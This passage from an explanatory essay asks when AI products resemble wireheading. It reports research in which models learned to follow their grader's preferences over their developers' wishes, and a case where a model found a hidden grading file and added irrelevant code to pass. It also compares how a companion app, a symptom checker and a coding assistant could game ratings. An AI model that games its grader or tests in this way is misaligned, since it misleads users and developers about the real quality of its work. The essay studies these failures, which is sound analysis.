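Both versions broke the promise less often in the right-hand column, where OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, and the gap grew from 16 points to 78 as training continued. A model that cared only about what its developers wanted would have broken it more often there. Both versions came from a run that developed o3's capabilities without safety training, so these results don't show how the released model behaved.

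The experiment doesn't quite meet Turner's standard, because a model that followed the grader's preference for a finished task also did the task. But it shows that a model can come to treat its grader's preferences as a guide separate from its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues stress that this can depend on context. A model might reason about its grader when coding but rely on habits that please users when chatting. A companion built on that model could then game its ratings through habit alone, while a coding assistant built on it could do so knowingly.

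### When the analogy fits

Comparing a product to wireheading is reasonable if three conditions hold together:

- The product can change the visible sign without changing the underlying condition.
- The metric responds only to the sign.
- No later signal corrects the mistake.

A companion app, a symptom checker and a coding assistant meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Companion app | Symptom checker | Coding assistant |
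| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | Isolation | Illness | Faulty code |
| Sign | Low mood in the evening | Worry | Failed tests |
| Can the product change only the sign? | Yes, with pleasant talk | Yes, with reassurance | Yes, by writing code to suit the tests |
| Does the metric respond only to the sign? | Yes, if it is a rating or a mood score | Yes, if it is a rating after the session | Often, if it is the share of tests passed |
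| Does a later signal correct it? | Seldom | Sometimes, but it may carry little weight | Usually, when the code breaks |

The wireheading analogy fits the companion app best when the user is lonely and the company relies on ratings, because neither is then likely to trace the user's growing isolation to the app. It wouldn't fit a nurse who sees friends at weekends and uses the app to unwind after night shifts, because the app isn't hiding any isolation. It also wouldn't fit if the company ran a randomised holdout to test whether an update affected how often users saw other people, and acted on the result.

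Corrections from a symptom checker's users may make no difference to which version the company chooses. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain use one, and 20 of them are seriously ill. One version reassures everyone. The 980 people who are not seriously ill give it five stars, and the other 20 return after their diagnosis to give it one star, so its average rating is 4.92. A more careful version sends all 20 to a doctor, along with 180 people who don't need one. If those 180 give it three stars for the wasted trip and everyone else gives it five, its average is 4.64. A company that went by average ratings would choose the version that missed every serious illness. If it counted missed illnesses separately, it would choose the careful version, and the analogy would no longer apply.

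The wireheading analogy usually fits coding assistants worst, because users run the code and complain when it fails. It fits better when a fault stays hidden for a long time, as with a security hole that nobody exploits for a year. Until someone exploits it, the user has working software and no reason to give the assistant a bad rating.

Coding assistants come closer to wireheading in the sense of a system that aims at its own reward. In one example that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a model found a hidden grading file and added an irrelevant piece of code because the file checked for it. The user's feelings played no role. Developers can often catch this by testing the finished model in ways not used in its training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that under such tests, the behaviour that earned a misaligned model reward in training may stop its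 developers from releasing it.
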